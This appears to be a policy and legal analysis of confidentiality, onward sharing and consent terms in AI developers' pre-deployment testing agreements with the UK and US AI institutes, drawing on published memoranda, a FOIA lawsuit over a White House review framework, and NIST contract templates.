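# Confidentiality and onward sharing in AI developers' pre-deployment testing agreements with governments

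## The agreements and the bodies that signed them

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates an AI model before the developer releases it. In the United Kingdom this is often the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and in the United States it is often a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Their staff test, for instance, whether a new model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, and how easily a user can get past its safeguards. Developers take part by agreement, but the detailed terms on which they hand over unreleased models do not appear to be public in either country, so outsiders learn about them mostly from announcements, signatories' statements and the institutes' visible practice.

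### Why governments need the developers, and why developers want secrecy

Nobody outside the company can run an unreleased model until its developer gives them an account or a copy. Testing after release would be too late, and it would also be weaker, because a public model refuses many dangerous requests and a tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model can do. For this reason, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. British testers have needed more than the model itself, and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with giving the institute "non-public tooling and safeguard details".

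Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that testing for national security risks depends on expertise that only the institutes and the agencies they work with have. The claim is plausible for weapons-related questions, where much of the relevant knowledge is classified, although a company announcing a partnership has reason to flatter its partner.

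In their announcements, the developers emphasize the benefits of testing and say little about confidentiality, but their reasons for wanting it can be inferred from what they share. A rival would like to know what the next model can do and when it will be released. A description of the safeguards helps anyone who wants to defeat them, and a copy of the model without safeguards is itself dangerous. An early test may also find a fault that the company then fixes, and the company will not want it reported as if customers would encounter it. Some technical work aims to reduce this exposure. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions a March 2026 project in which the US institute and the nonprofit OpenMined set out to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential.

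### From early access to signed agreements

Britain was the first country to announce an access commitment from AI developers. In the UK government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The speech only summarised the companies' promise, and a week later The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what they had pledged to share.

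UK AISI opened in November 2023, and Google DeepMind has worked with it on testing since then, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that UK AISI had carried out a pre-deployment test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released in June 2024. His post is quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). These statements are good evidence that testing took place, but they don't show what the terms were.

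The first US agreements followed on 29 August 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a separate memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of intended cooperation that is usually not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the US institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The announcement also included a plan to give the two companies feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration" with the British institute. So the US institute expected from the start that the two institutes would discuss the models they tested. The announcement does not specify whether the memoranda permitted the US institute to pass on its results, or which ones.

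Those memoranda have since been renegotiated, so the 2024 announcement describes superseded terms. On 5 May 2026, the US institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST added that the parties to the earlier partnerships had renegotiated them to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Neither statement gives the date of the renegotiation or lists the changes.

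The 2024 announcement names the British institute as a partner, while the 2026 announcement names no foreign partner. The later announcement describes how evaluators from across the US government may take part, how an interagency group (the TRAINS Taskforce) gives feedback, and how the agreements support testing in classified environments. The absence of a foreign partner from the press release is weak evidence about the contracts, but it is enough reason not to assume that the redrafted agreements kept the British role.

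By that date the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major US frontier laboratory now took part, but its count of five companies excludes Meta.

Microsoft announced a British agreement on the same day as its American one. It covers research into how to evaluate high-risk capabilities, how well safeguards work, and how conversational systems behave in sensitive contexts. Microsoft wrote in general terms of testing its frontier models with both institutes. Neither Microsoft nor the AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* mentions British access before release, so the partnership does not prove such access.

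Between the two American rounds, the British government also signed broader memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These cover public services, infrastructure and science as well as security, and are easy to mistake for testing-access agreements, under which an institute receives a model to test. Google DeepMind has several arrangements with the government. Its testing work with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates from 2023. In December 2025 the two signed a research memorandum that provides for joint publications and shared access to data and ideas. UK AISI described it as building on the existing testing and as part of a wider partnership between Google DeepMind and the institute's parent department. That partnership has its own memorandum.

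### The institutes and their names

The UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the same week it signed the memorandum with Anthropic. ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* covered both. The institute kept the initials AISI, which the American body also used.

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Carvao, 2025). Its remit also changed. Under the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, assess the systems of foreign adversaries, and represent US interests against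 burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The statement does not list joint work with allied institutes among these tasks, but such work continued for at least some time. After the renaming, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote of its "successful collaboration with CAISI". The UK institute's remit looks wider, judging by its partnerships, which also cover AI's effects on the labour market and on people in vulnerable situations.

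In the autumn of 2026 the American centre, CAISI, was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, describes CAISSI as the centre that "until recently" had the older title. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* has the same six items as CAISI's, in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of two mentions of one NIST laboratory.

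The date of the name change is less certain. In the summer, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still used CAISI in its profile of the body's new acting director. By 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used CAISSI. NIST adopted the vocabulary more generally at about that time. Its topic page on artificial intelligence, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new title by 30 September 2026. Nothing in the new task list suggests that CAISI's agreements with developers lapsed when its name changed, but their continuation is an inference.

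Changes in who runs the centre may matter more to a developer than changes in its name. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and CNA relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. The centre has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A company that agreed to share confidential information with a standards laboratory might reasonably ask who now sees the test results.

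### Four things that can cross a border

"Sharing test results" with another government covers several things that carry quite different risks. Suppose an institute wants to know whether an unreleased model can break into a company's network. The testers build a mock network, let the model attack it 50 times, and record what happens. This test involves four separate items.

| Item | In this test | Who controls it at the outset |
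|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The login that lets testers run the model with its refusals switched off | The developer |
| Raw test outputs | The 50 transcripts, some of which contain working attack code | The institute holds them, but the developer's model produced them |
| Findings | "The model got in on 12 of 50 attempts" | The institute, which drew them from confidential access |
| Test methods | The mock network, the instructions and the scoring program | The institute, if it built them without the developer's secrets |

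Another government that receives the login can run any test it likes. One that receives the transcripts gets the attack code along with the evidence. The finding is a single sentence that is of no use to hackers but may greatly interest competitors. The method is usually the easiest to share, since a second institute can apply it to any model it can access itself. But a test that relies on a developer's private description of its safeguards reveals part of that description. And when a company and an institute build methods together, as Microsoft and NIST plan to do with shared frameworks, datasets and workflows, someone has to decide who may pass them on.

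Agreements between governments can cover some of these items and leave out others. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists aims for cooperation with Britain that include sharing information on AI capabilities and risks (roughly, findings) and best practices for testing (methods). Access was at issue in 2026, when the Trump administration asked developers not to share unreleased models with UK AISI and later dropped the request, according to the Telegraph's account in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

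### Non-disclosure, onward sharing and consent

A non-disclosure duty forbids revealing specified information except to permitted recipients or for permitted purposes. Its scope depends on how the agreement defines those terms. If the specified information is "what the developer supplies", the duty covers the login and the safeguard documents, but arguably not the score of 12 out of 50, which the institute worked out itself. A developer that wants the score protected has to extend the definition to results derived from its material. The permitted recipients might be the institute's own staff, every agency of the same government, or a named institute abroad.

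Onward sharing is when a government gives a third party, here mainly another government, information or access it received from a developer. It does not include a developer dealing with both governments itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they gave UK AISI access to their models while also working with CAISI. If CAISI had sent its own transcripts to UK AISI, that would have been onward sharing, even if UK AISI already had access to the same model.

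Developer consent is the developer's permission for a particular disclosure or a class of disclosures. The developer can give it in advance, in the agreement itself, or case by case when the institute asks. Consent releases the institute from a duty it owes the developer. It does not remove other limits, such as a document's classification or an objection from the home government. The home government is that of the country where the developer is based, which for these companies is usually the United States.

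### What "voluntary" and "non-binding" mean

An agreement is voluntary if no law forces a party to enter it. The framework for testing models' hacking abilities that the White House completed in August 2026 is voluntary in this sense, because the government invites laboratories to take part and does not compel them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). "Binding" describes what happens if a party fails to do what it promised. The two are independent, so a voluntary agreement can still be binding, as a lease is for a tenant who chose to sign it and now owes the rent.

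The British memoranda are voluntary and non-binding. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed, Google DeepMind is to provide UK AISI with "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The memorandum runs for 36 months, but DSIT would have no legal claim under it if the company stopped providing that access.

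The same document is "without prejudice to any existing or future binding agreements", meaning that it does not affect them. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) use nearly the same words. Anthropic's memorandum with Australia, published by the Australian Government (2026), is likewise "not intended to have legal effect" and allows the parties to make separate arrangements for specific areas.

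None of these four texts imposes a duty to keep information about models secret. The closest is a paragraph on data in the Google DeepMind memorandum, which concerns privacy law and personal data. If UK AISI owes these developers a contractual duty of non-disclosure, that duty must be in a different document. The formula doesn't prove that such a contract exists, since careful drafters would include it either way, but it is consistent with one.

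Pairing a loose memorandum with a strict secrecy contract makes sense. The memorandum can be loose because neither side can say in advance which models will be ready, when, or in what version, and both may want to be free to stop. A leak is much easier to define in advance and impossible to undo, so a developer will want an enforceable promise of secrecy before testing begins.

It is less clear whether the American memoranda are legally binding. Jackson described those of 2024 as non-legally binding, but NIST did not say either way in its announcement. Even if Jackson is right, confidentiality may still be legally required. The parties may have included a binding confidentiality clause in an otherwise non-binding memorandum, signed a separate contract, or relied on the duties that federal employees already have.

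## What is public about the terms, and what is withheld

Only the text of an agreement could show for certain whether it contains a binding secrecy clause. No text appears to be public for the 2024 memoranda between the US institute and Anthropic and OpenAI, their renegotiated versions, or the 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. No redacted copy seems to have been released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies, and none seems to appear in a court exhibit. The British testing-access agreements do not appear to be public either. Outsiders therefore cannot quote a clause on confidentiality, onward sharing or consent from any of these US or British agreements. A developer can read its own agreement, but probably not its competitors'.

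### Weighing the evidence

Without an agreement's text, outsiders have to reconstruct its terms from other evidence. The text is the best evidence of what the parties promised, provided that it is the current version and includes the definitions. A signatory's statement is the next best, since signatories know the terms, although they choose which ones to mention. Observed practice is weaker because it can have several explanations. If an institute passes test results abroad, for example, an outsider can't tell from the transfer whether the contract already permitted it, the developer agreed by email that week, or the institute decided that the results were never confidential. The weakest evidence is inference, for instance from what a careful lawyer would have drafted.

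Anthropic wrote in a 2024 post, quoted by MeriTalk, that UK AISI had shared its Claude 3.5 Sonnet results with the US institute as part of a memorandum of understanding. This is good evidence that the results were shared, but Anthropic did not say whether anyone had asked its permission.

The ranking has exceptions. A recent statement can outweigh an older text if the parties have renegotiated in between, as they did with the 2024 memoranda. An omission also means more in a complete contract than in a press release. If a complete contract has no secrecy clause, the parties did not agree to secrecy in that contract. Readers can infer very little from a press release that doesn't mention secrecy, because its writer had no reason to list every term. For example, NIST's email bulletin on the 2024 agreements contained only the first paragraphs of the full announcement and a link to the rest. It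 left out the sentence about the British institute, so a subscriber who read only the bulletin might have concluded that Britain had no role.

### NIST's announcements of 2024 and 2026

According to NIST's full announcement, the 2024 agreements provide for access to models and for joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and reduce those risks. In a later sentence, which begins with "Additionally", NIST states only that the US institute "plans" to give feedback together with UK AISI.

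NIST published the plan in the same announcement as the agreements, presumably with the companies' knowledge, so it is reasonable to infer that neither company objected to the two institutes discussing its models. But the plan does not establish a right under the memoranda, and the feedback was to go to the companies rather than to the UK institute. There is much less basis for inferring a clause that let the US institute hand over transcripts or a login.

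The US and UK institutes also had a memorandum with each other. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* described it as an agreement to work together on research and guidance, with the aim of a common approach to testing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is a party to it, so the institutes could not use it to give consent on either company's behalf.

In 2024, NIST did not mention secrecy or say how long the memoranda would last, who could publish results, or whether other federal agencies would see them. It also did not define a "major" new model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not address these points either. In a statement quoted in SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*, he welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models" and said it was important for such testing to happen at the national level.

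The May 2026 announcement has more about how information moves. NIST wrote that the agreements "support information-sharing", without saying who shares what with whom. The rest of the sentence partly clarifies this by referring to voluntary product improvements, which require the centre to tell a developer what it found, and to "a clear understanding in government" of AI capabilities and of international competition, which requires the centre to tell other officials. Nothing in the sentence suggests sharing with a foreign institute.

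NIST was more definite about other agencies, whose evaluators may take part in tests and will then see at least some of the outputs. If the centre owes developers a non-disclosure duty, either that duty must allow for recipients outside NIST or the other agencies must have made their own promises. Either way, people beyond the centre's small staff can see a developer's information. To find out how many, a company would have to check how its agreement defines the government side.

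NIST also wrote that the agreements "were drafted with the flexibility required to rapidly respond" to advances in AI. That could mean broad definitions, short terms, or annexes that the parties rewrite for each model. The announcement contains nothing to indicate which, and nothing on secrecy, publication, duration or developer consent.

In September 2025, between the announcements, NIST (2025) reported that CAISI and UK AISI had together evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and it referred readers to the companies' own blog posts for the resulting security improvements. This observed practice is consistent with an arrangement in which the developer decides what the public learns about its weaknesses, but it is equally consistent with NIST simply being courteous to the companies.

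The other document is an agreement between the two governments. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and that of the United Kingdom, the two institutes are to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange "talent". The item on the institutes does not mention test results or access to unreleased models. The exchange of staff could still matter to a developer, because a British tester who spends six months at the American centre will learn about unreleased models unless she works only on other matters. A secrecy clause that covers documents may do little to stop her from sharing what she remembers when she returns home.

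### The British and Australian partnership memoranda

The UK and Australian governments have published the partnership memoranda they signed with developers. These are separate from the unpublished testing-access agreements and impose no duty of secrecy, but they contain some wording on exchanging information, which varies by company.

Anthropic's memorandum with DSIT, signed on 13 February 2025, gives the least detail about testing. One sentence provides that the two will continue their research collaboration "through Anthropic's partnership with AI Security Institute (AISI)". The memorandum refers to that partnership as already existing, but does not set out its terms or mention access to models. Its most concrete promise of information concerns the Anthropic Economic Index, which is data on how people use the company's models and has little to do with testing.

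OpenAI signed a memorandum with the UK government in July 2025. DSIT and the company gave economic growth and better lives as their aims, and OpenAI (2025) also described the memorandum as a way to unlock AI's economic and social benefits. Bathgate's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* highlighted a possible new programme, in addition to the company's existing work with UK AISI, through which the two could share technical information or create safeguards. This possible programme does not yet create a duty to share information or set rules on who may see it afterwards.

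Of the published texts, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) comes closest to a term about model information. Besides priority access for UK AISI, it provides for "enhanced technical information exchange on frontier AI capabilities and their real-world impacts", giving signs of accelerating progress, economic effects and emerging security risks as examples. It has no list of permitted recipients and no rule on passing the information to another government. Nothing in it confines the information to UK AISI, since the British party is the whole department.

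The other party to the memorandum is Google LLC, with an address in Mountain View, California, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. This suggests that a negotiator should check which company signs before assuming that Google DeepMind's home government is Britain.

Of these arrangements, only Google DeepMind's separate research memorandum with the UK AI Security Institute has a known term on publication, which provides for joint publications. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* gives the first topics as how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how AI affects economic activity. Research teams that write a paper together will naturally agree on what goes into it, so this term is weak evidence of how publication is handled when one side tests the other's unreleased product and may find something embarrassing.

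Anthropic's memorandum with the Australian Government, signed on 1 April 2026, provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations with safety and security institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute". This wording could include institutions in other countries, although the drafters more likely meant other Australian bodies. Under either reading, it covers only what Anthropic will do with those institutions and doesn't permit the Australian Government to pass anything on. The Australian Government published this memorandum in full, but published only an overview of its memorandum with Britain. Any limits on what the Australian and British institutes may tell each other would probably be in the full text of the memorandum with Britain.

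### The UK government's refusal to name tested models

On 2 January 2026 a parliamentarian asked the British government whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI access to their latest models before release, as the question said Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT, replied on 14 January in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it is testing or has access to, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". UK AISI aims to publish results where those sensitivities allow.

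The refusal extends beyond test results to whether the institute has a given model at all. Yet developers have announced some of these tests themselves. This could be because the institute owes developers a duty of confidentiality that leaves them free to speak about their own models, or because government policy is to leave such announcements to the companies.

Narayan cited sensitivities and did not mention a contract, so his answer is good evidence of how the government behaves but weak evidence of what it has promised. He did not mention developer consent either, so "where possible" might mean that the developer has to agree before UK AISI publishes, or that the institute weighs the company's interests and then decides alone.

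### The Protect Democracy suit

The best-documented attempt to force disclosure of the terms of government testing concerns the White House framework of 2026. In that attempt, Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit that litigates over the use of executive power, did not ask for the 2024 memoranda, and none of the disputed records is described as one of them.

President Trump ordered the framework in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), developers would ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", then give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access before providing the model to any other entity. Selected "trusted partners" could also get early access. If this summary is accurate, a foreign institute would have to wait until the exclusive period ended, unless the unpublished framework has an exception.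 The order provides for a classified process to set the threshold for coverage, but it does not classify the framework itself.

Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note for developers, adds that the order directs the use of confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual property protections for models under review. A public document therefore calls for confidentiality under the framework, but no known public document does so for CAISI's agreements. How that instruction is carried out under the framework is not public.

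The administration showed the framework to companies but did not release it to the public. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others at a meeting on 4 August. Forlini could not tell whether it was final, though a White House official had told reporters the day before that it was complete. The official also said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

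*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (The Daily Signal, 2026) reports defences of this secrecy on grounds of national security and because the document is still evolving. In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, responds that the government might have good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. The distinction is fair because test questions lose their value once developers can train a model on them, but a rule about who receives the answers still works when it is public.

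Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) on 7 August to the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The request has six categories, covering the framework's text, the companies involved and its legal authority, and the terms, companies and legal authority for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which government and industry coordinate on software vulnerabilities. It did not go to NIST, which is also part of the Commerce Department, so even if it fully succeeds, it is unlikely to produce CAISI's agreements. Someone who wants those would have to ask NIST.

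The nonprofit sued on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and to hand over all non-exempt records by 30 September, with an index justifying each withholding. The nonprofit did not ask for classified benchmarks or thresholds, and it does not oppose testing. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), its page on the case, calls for rigorous testing of frontier models.

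On 15 September the parties filed a joint status report in which the plaintiff narrowed its request to four categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

- the text of the framework;
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE;
- documents identifying the trusted partners;
- records identifying the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE.

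The companies taking part in the framework dropped out as a category of their own.

ONCD replied on 30 October for all four bodies. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and withheld every page. It said it could not separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny gives the contents of the index as follows.

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
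| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a model, June to September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified national security information. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute shields, and ONCD cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as that statute. Companies' confidential business information falls under Exemption 4. Exemption 5 lets the government withhold its own privileged communications, and ONCD relied on the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. No document in the index is described as terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE.

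Bot Mutiny is a minor outlet, but it worked from the letter and index that Protect Democracy had posted. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal from a copy of the letter and adds that it came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. The refusal is thus well supported, but the page counts and which exemptions were matched to which records depend on Bot Mutiny's reading.

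Some of the government's grounds look open to challenge. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, and in August an official referred to the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it since, or may regard parts of it as classified, but it would have to explain the change. The privilege for internal deliberation generally protects advice given before a decision, not the decision itself, so it matters whether the seven-page framework was final, as the official claimed, or still evolving. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the framework do not have executive privilege. No ruling on these questions seems to have been reported by 4 December 2026.

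A developer can learn the most about how the government treats what companies give it from the 28 messages. ONCD argues that the names of the trusted partners derive from confidential customer lists that companies submitted, so the government's own messages deserve protection as well. A company that wants findings drawn from its model kept secret would make the same kind of argument. If someone asked NIST for the CAISI agreements, NIST might well claim Exemption 4 for some of their terms. It would have to justify that claim for each document, and the withholding of the framework would not determine whether the exemption applied.

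### The evidence for each term

The table leaves out the White House framework and gives the best evidence on the testing agreements themselves. No entry rests on agreement text.

| Term | CAISI's agreements with developers | UK AISI's testing access |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Inference. Developers supply models without safeguards, so some duty is likely, but no published clause or signatory's statement confirms one. | Government statement. Narayan cited commercial and security sensitivities, not a contractual duty. |
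| Duration | None. NIST gave no end date, and the renegotiation shows only that the terms can change. | None. The 36 months in the Google DeepMind memorandum are the length of the wider partnership. |
| Publication | Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves published the fixes that followed tests in 2025, as NIST reported. | Government statement. UK AISI aims to publish results where possible, according to Narayan. |
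| Other agencies | Signatory's statement. Evaluators from across government may take part, according to NIST. | Weak inference. The party to the published partnership memoranda is the department, DSIT, not the institute alone. |
| Foreign governments | Signatory's statement, now superseded. In 2024 NIST announced a plan to give feedback in collaboration with UK AISI. It named no foreign partner in May 2026. | Signatory's statement about practice. Anthropic reported in 2024 that UK AISI had shared results with the US institute, as MeriTalk relates. |
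| Developer consent | None. No public clause or statement establishes whether the developer must agree to a disclosure. | None. Neither Narayan nor the published memoranda address it. |

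## How non-disclosure clauses work in NIST's published contracts

NIST has published several of the contract forms it uses for research with companies. They show how NIST's lawyers write secrecy clauses and which words decide whether a clause covers a given document or test result. The text of NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic is not public, and the published forms don't prove what those agreements contain.

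Most of the forms are cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), contracts under which a federal laboratory and an outside party pool staff, equipment or other resources for a research project. CAISI signed one with OpenMined for work on confidential evaluation, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. It is not known whether any of CAISI's testing agreements with developers is also a CRADA.

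The best-known CRADA in this field is the one for the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a research group open to any organisation with expertise, data or models to contribute. The December 2023 template is no longer a reliable guide to what members sign. NIST retitled and expanded the consortium in May 2026, then sent draft amendments to all original members with active agreements, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*. New applicants receive the current template only if they qualify, according to NIST's application page. The consortium's work also differs from pre-deployment testing. The amended agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to a set text, which includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium".

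NIST's general template, the *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), is in one way closer to model testing than the consortium's agreement is, because it is a contract between NIST and a single company. The consortium's clauses may differ from the template's, so what follows may not apply to a consortium member's agreement.

### Supplied information and created information

The general template sorts information mainly by origin, and its non-disclosure clause covers only "Proprietary Information". This is confidential scientific, business or financial information that the company developed exclusively at private expense and provides to NIST during the project. "CRADA Data" is all recorded information, including software, that either side first produces in carrying out the project.

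The clause therefore covers a developer's description of its safeguards, because the developer wrote it beforehand with its own money. It doesn't cover a tester's score sheet, even if the company would be harmed more by a competitor obtaining that. The words "exclusively at private expense" could also exclude a safeguard that the developer built partly with a federal grant.

Transcripts are harder to classify. Proprietary Information includes data that the company creates during the project, but only if it does so alone and at its own research facilities. When a NIST tester prompts a model running on the developer's servers, the reply is generated on the developer's machines, but the developer didn't create it alone. The transcript is therefore more naturally read as CRADA Data, though a developer could still argue that its own model wrote every word of the reply.

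Information also falls outside the definition in six cases:

- NIST already had it.
- It is or becomes public through no fault of NIST.
- NIST receives it from someone who owes no duty of confidentiality.
- The company gives it to a third party without imposing such a duty.
- NIST discloses it with the company's prior written approval.
- NIST develops it independently, without reference to what the company disclosed.

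A developer that works with two governments could trigger the fourth exception by accident. For example, it might send the same safeguard design to CAISI under this template and to UK AISI under only a non-binding memorandum. If UK AISI owes no duty of confidentiality, the design stops being Proprietary Information in the United States as well. To be sure the design is protected in either country, the developer therefore needs both agencies to owe it a duty of confidentiality.

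### Marking

The company must place a notice on all the Proprietary Information it delivers. NIST's template does not specify what happens if the company omits the notice. An unmarked document can still qualify as Proprietary Information, because the definition does not mention marking. But the company has broken its obligation, and a tester who forwards the document can fairly argue that nothing on it indicated it was secret.

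The National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), part of the Energy Department, avoids this doubt in its *Short Form CRADA* (2026). The contract makes the mark part of the definition of Proprietary Information, so an unmarked document does not qualify. This rule is easier to apply but harsher on a company that forgets to mark a document.

Neither approach works well for a model. A developer can stamp a PDF, but if it gives testers a login, it would have to put the notice in the accompanying email or on the sign-in screen. NIST's template also has no procedure for marking what engineers say in meetings as confidential. Commercial contracts often let the speaker confirm in writing, within a set number of days, that a conversation was confidential.

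### Permitted uses and recipients

NIST may use Proprietary Information only for the purposes stated in the research plan, an annex that describes the project. The company may share only what the plan requires. A vague plan weakens the non-disclosure clause because almost any use will fit the plan.

Without the company's written consent, NIST may not disclose the information to "any other person, firm, corporation, partnership, association or other entity". The list does not mention governments, but "other entity" is broad enough to include a foreign institute. It probably also includes other US agencies, since the contract is with NIST, not the United States as a whole. Under this wording, CAISI would need written consent to send a safeguard design to UK AISI. A research plan that described joint testing with UK AISI might amount to consent, because the plan is part of the agreement the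 company signs, but a separate sentence giving consent would be safer. Negotiators do not have to accept this rule and could agree on a different one.

The annex also bars anyone who is not a NIST employee from NIST's project team. If evaluators from across the government take part as NIST described, CAISI's May 2026 agreements must have changed or dropped that rule. This is a good reason not to assume that those agreements follow the general template.

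NIST promises only its "best efforts" to keep the information confidential, so a leak despite proper care may not be a breach. It can also release information when FOIA or another law requires it. NIST must promptly tell the company about any request and consult it, but NIST then decides whether it can lawfully withhold the information, and it is not liable to the company if it decides it cannot. Staff also keep their legal rights to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general.

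The template treats part of the agreement itself as confidential. NIST considers the company's contributions and the research plan to be proprietary business information, but either party may disclose the project's title. If CAISI's agreements follow the same practice, NIST might respond to a FOIA request for one by releasing the standard clauses and withholding the annex that describes the tests.

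### Foreign governments

Most of the template's clauses on foreign parties concern who controls the company. The company must certify whether a foreign government or company controls it, and NIST can end the agreement immediately if it comes under such control. The company must also comply with US export laws. No clause specifically covers NIST sharing information with a foreign government, so the general rule applies, under which NIST needs written consent to share Proprietary Information but has no comparable duty for CRADA Data.

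A foreign government might also receive information by joining a research consortium. In 2026 NIST published a sample CRADA for a consortium on food testing. Under it, NIST may admit foreign governmental bodies at its discretion, and may let other members use a company's contributions where it thinks this necessary for the research. A company that signed such a contract would be agreeing to this in advance, perhaps without knowing which governments would later join, so it should read the membership rules as carefully as the secrecy clause.

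### Results and publication review

Under the general template, NIST and the company exchange all CRADA Data, and each may use it for its own purposes, consistent with its other obligations. Before either makes CRADA Data public, the other has 30 days to check the text for Proprietary Information and for inventions that still need patent protection. The review is limited to these purposes, so a company cannot block a true finding merely because it is embarrassing.

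The 30-day review applies only to public disclosure, such as a blog post. If CAISI sent a finding to UK AISI in a confidential email, the 30 days would not start, and the developer could receive no notice of the transfer. This is probably the template's largest gap on onward sharing.

NIST can write stronger protection for results. The food consortium's agreement defines "Protected CRADA Information" as information that NIST generates using a company's contributions and that would be confidential if it had come from a company. For a fixed period, NIST may not disclose it to any third party without the company's written permission. The parties to that agreement are to exchange no Proprietary Information, so the protection is only for information that NIST generates. A model developer would want both categories. NETL's form has both, though a party has to mark the generated information as well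 as the proprietary information.

### The ARIA data transfer agreement

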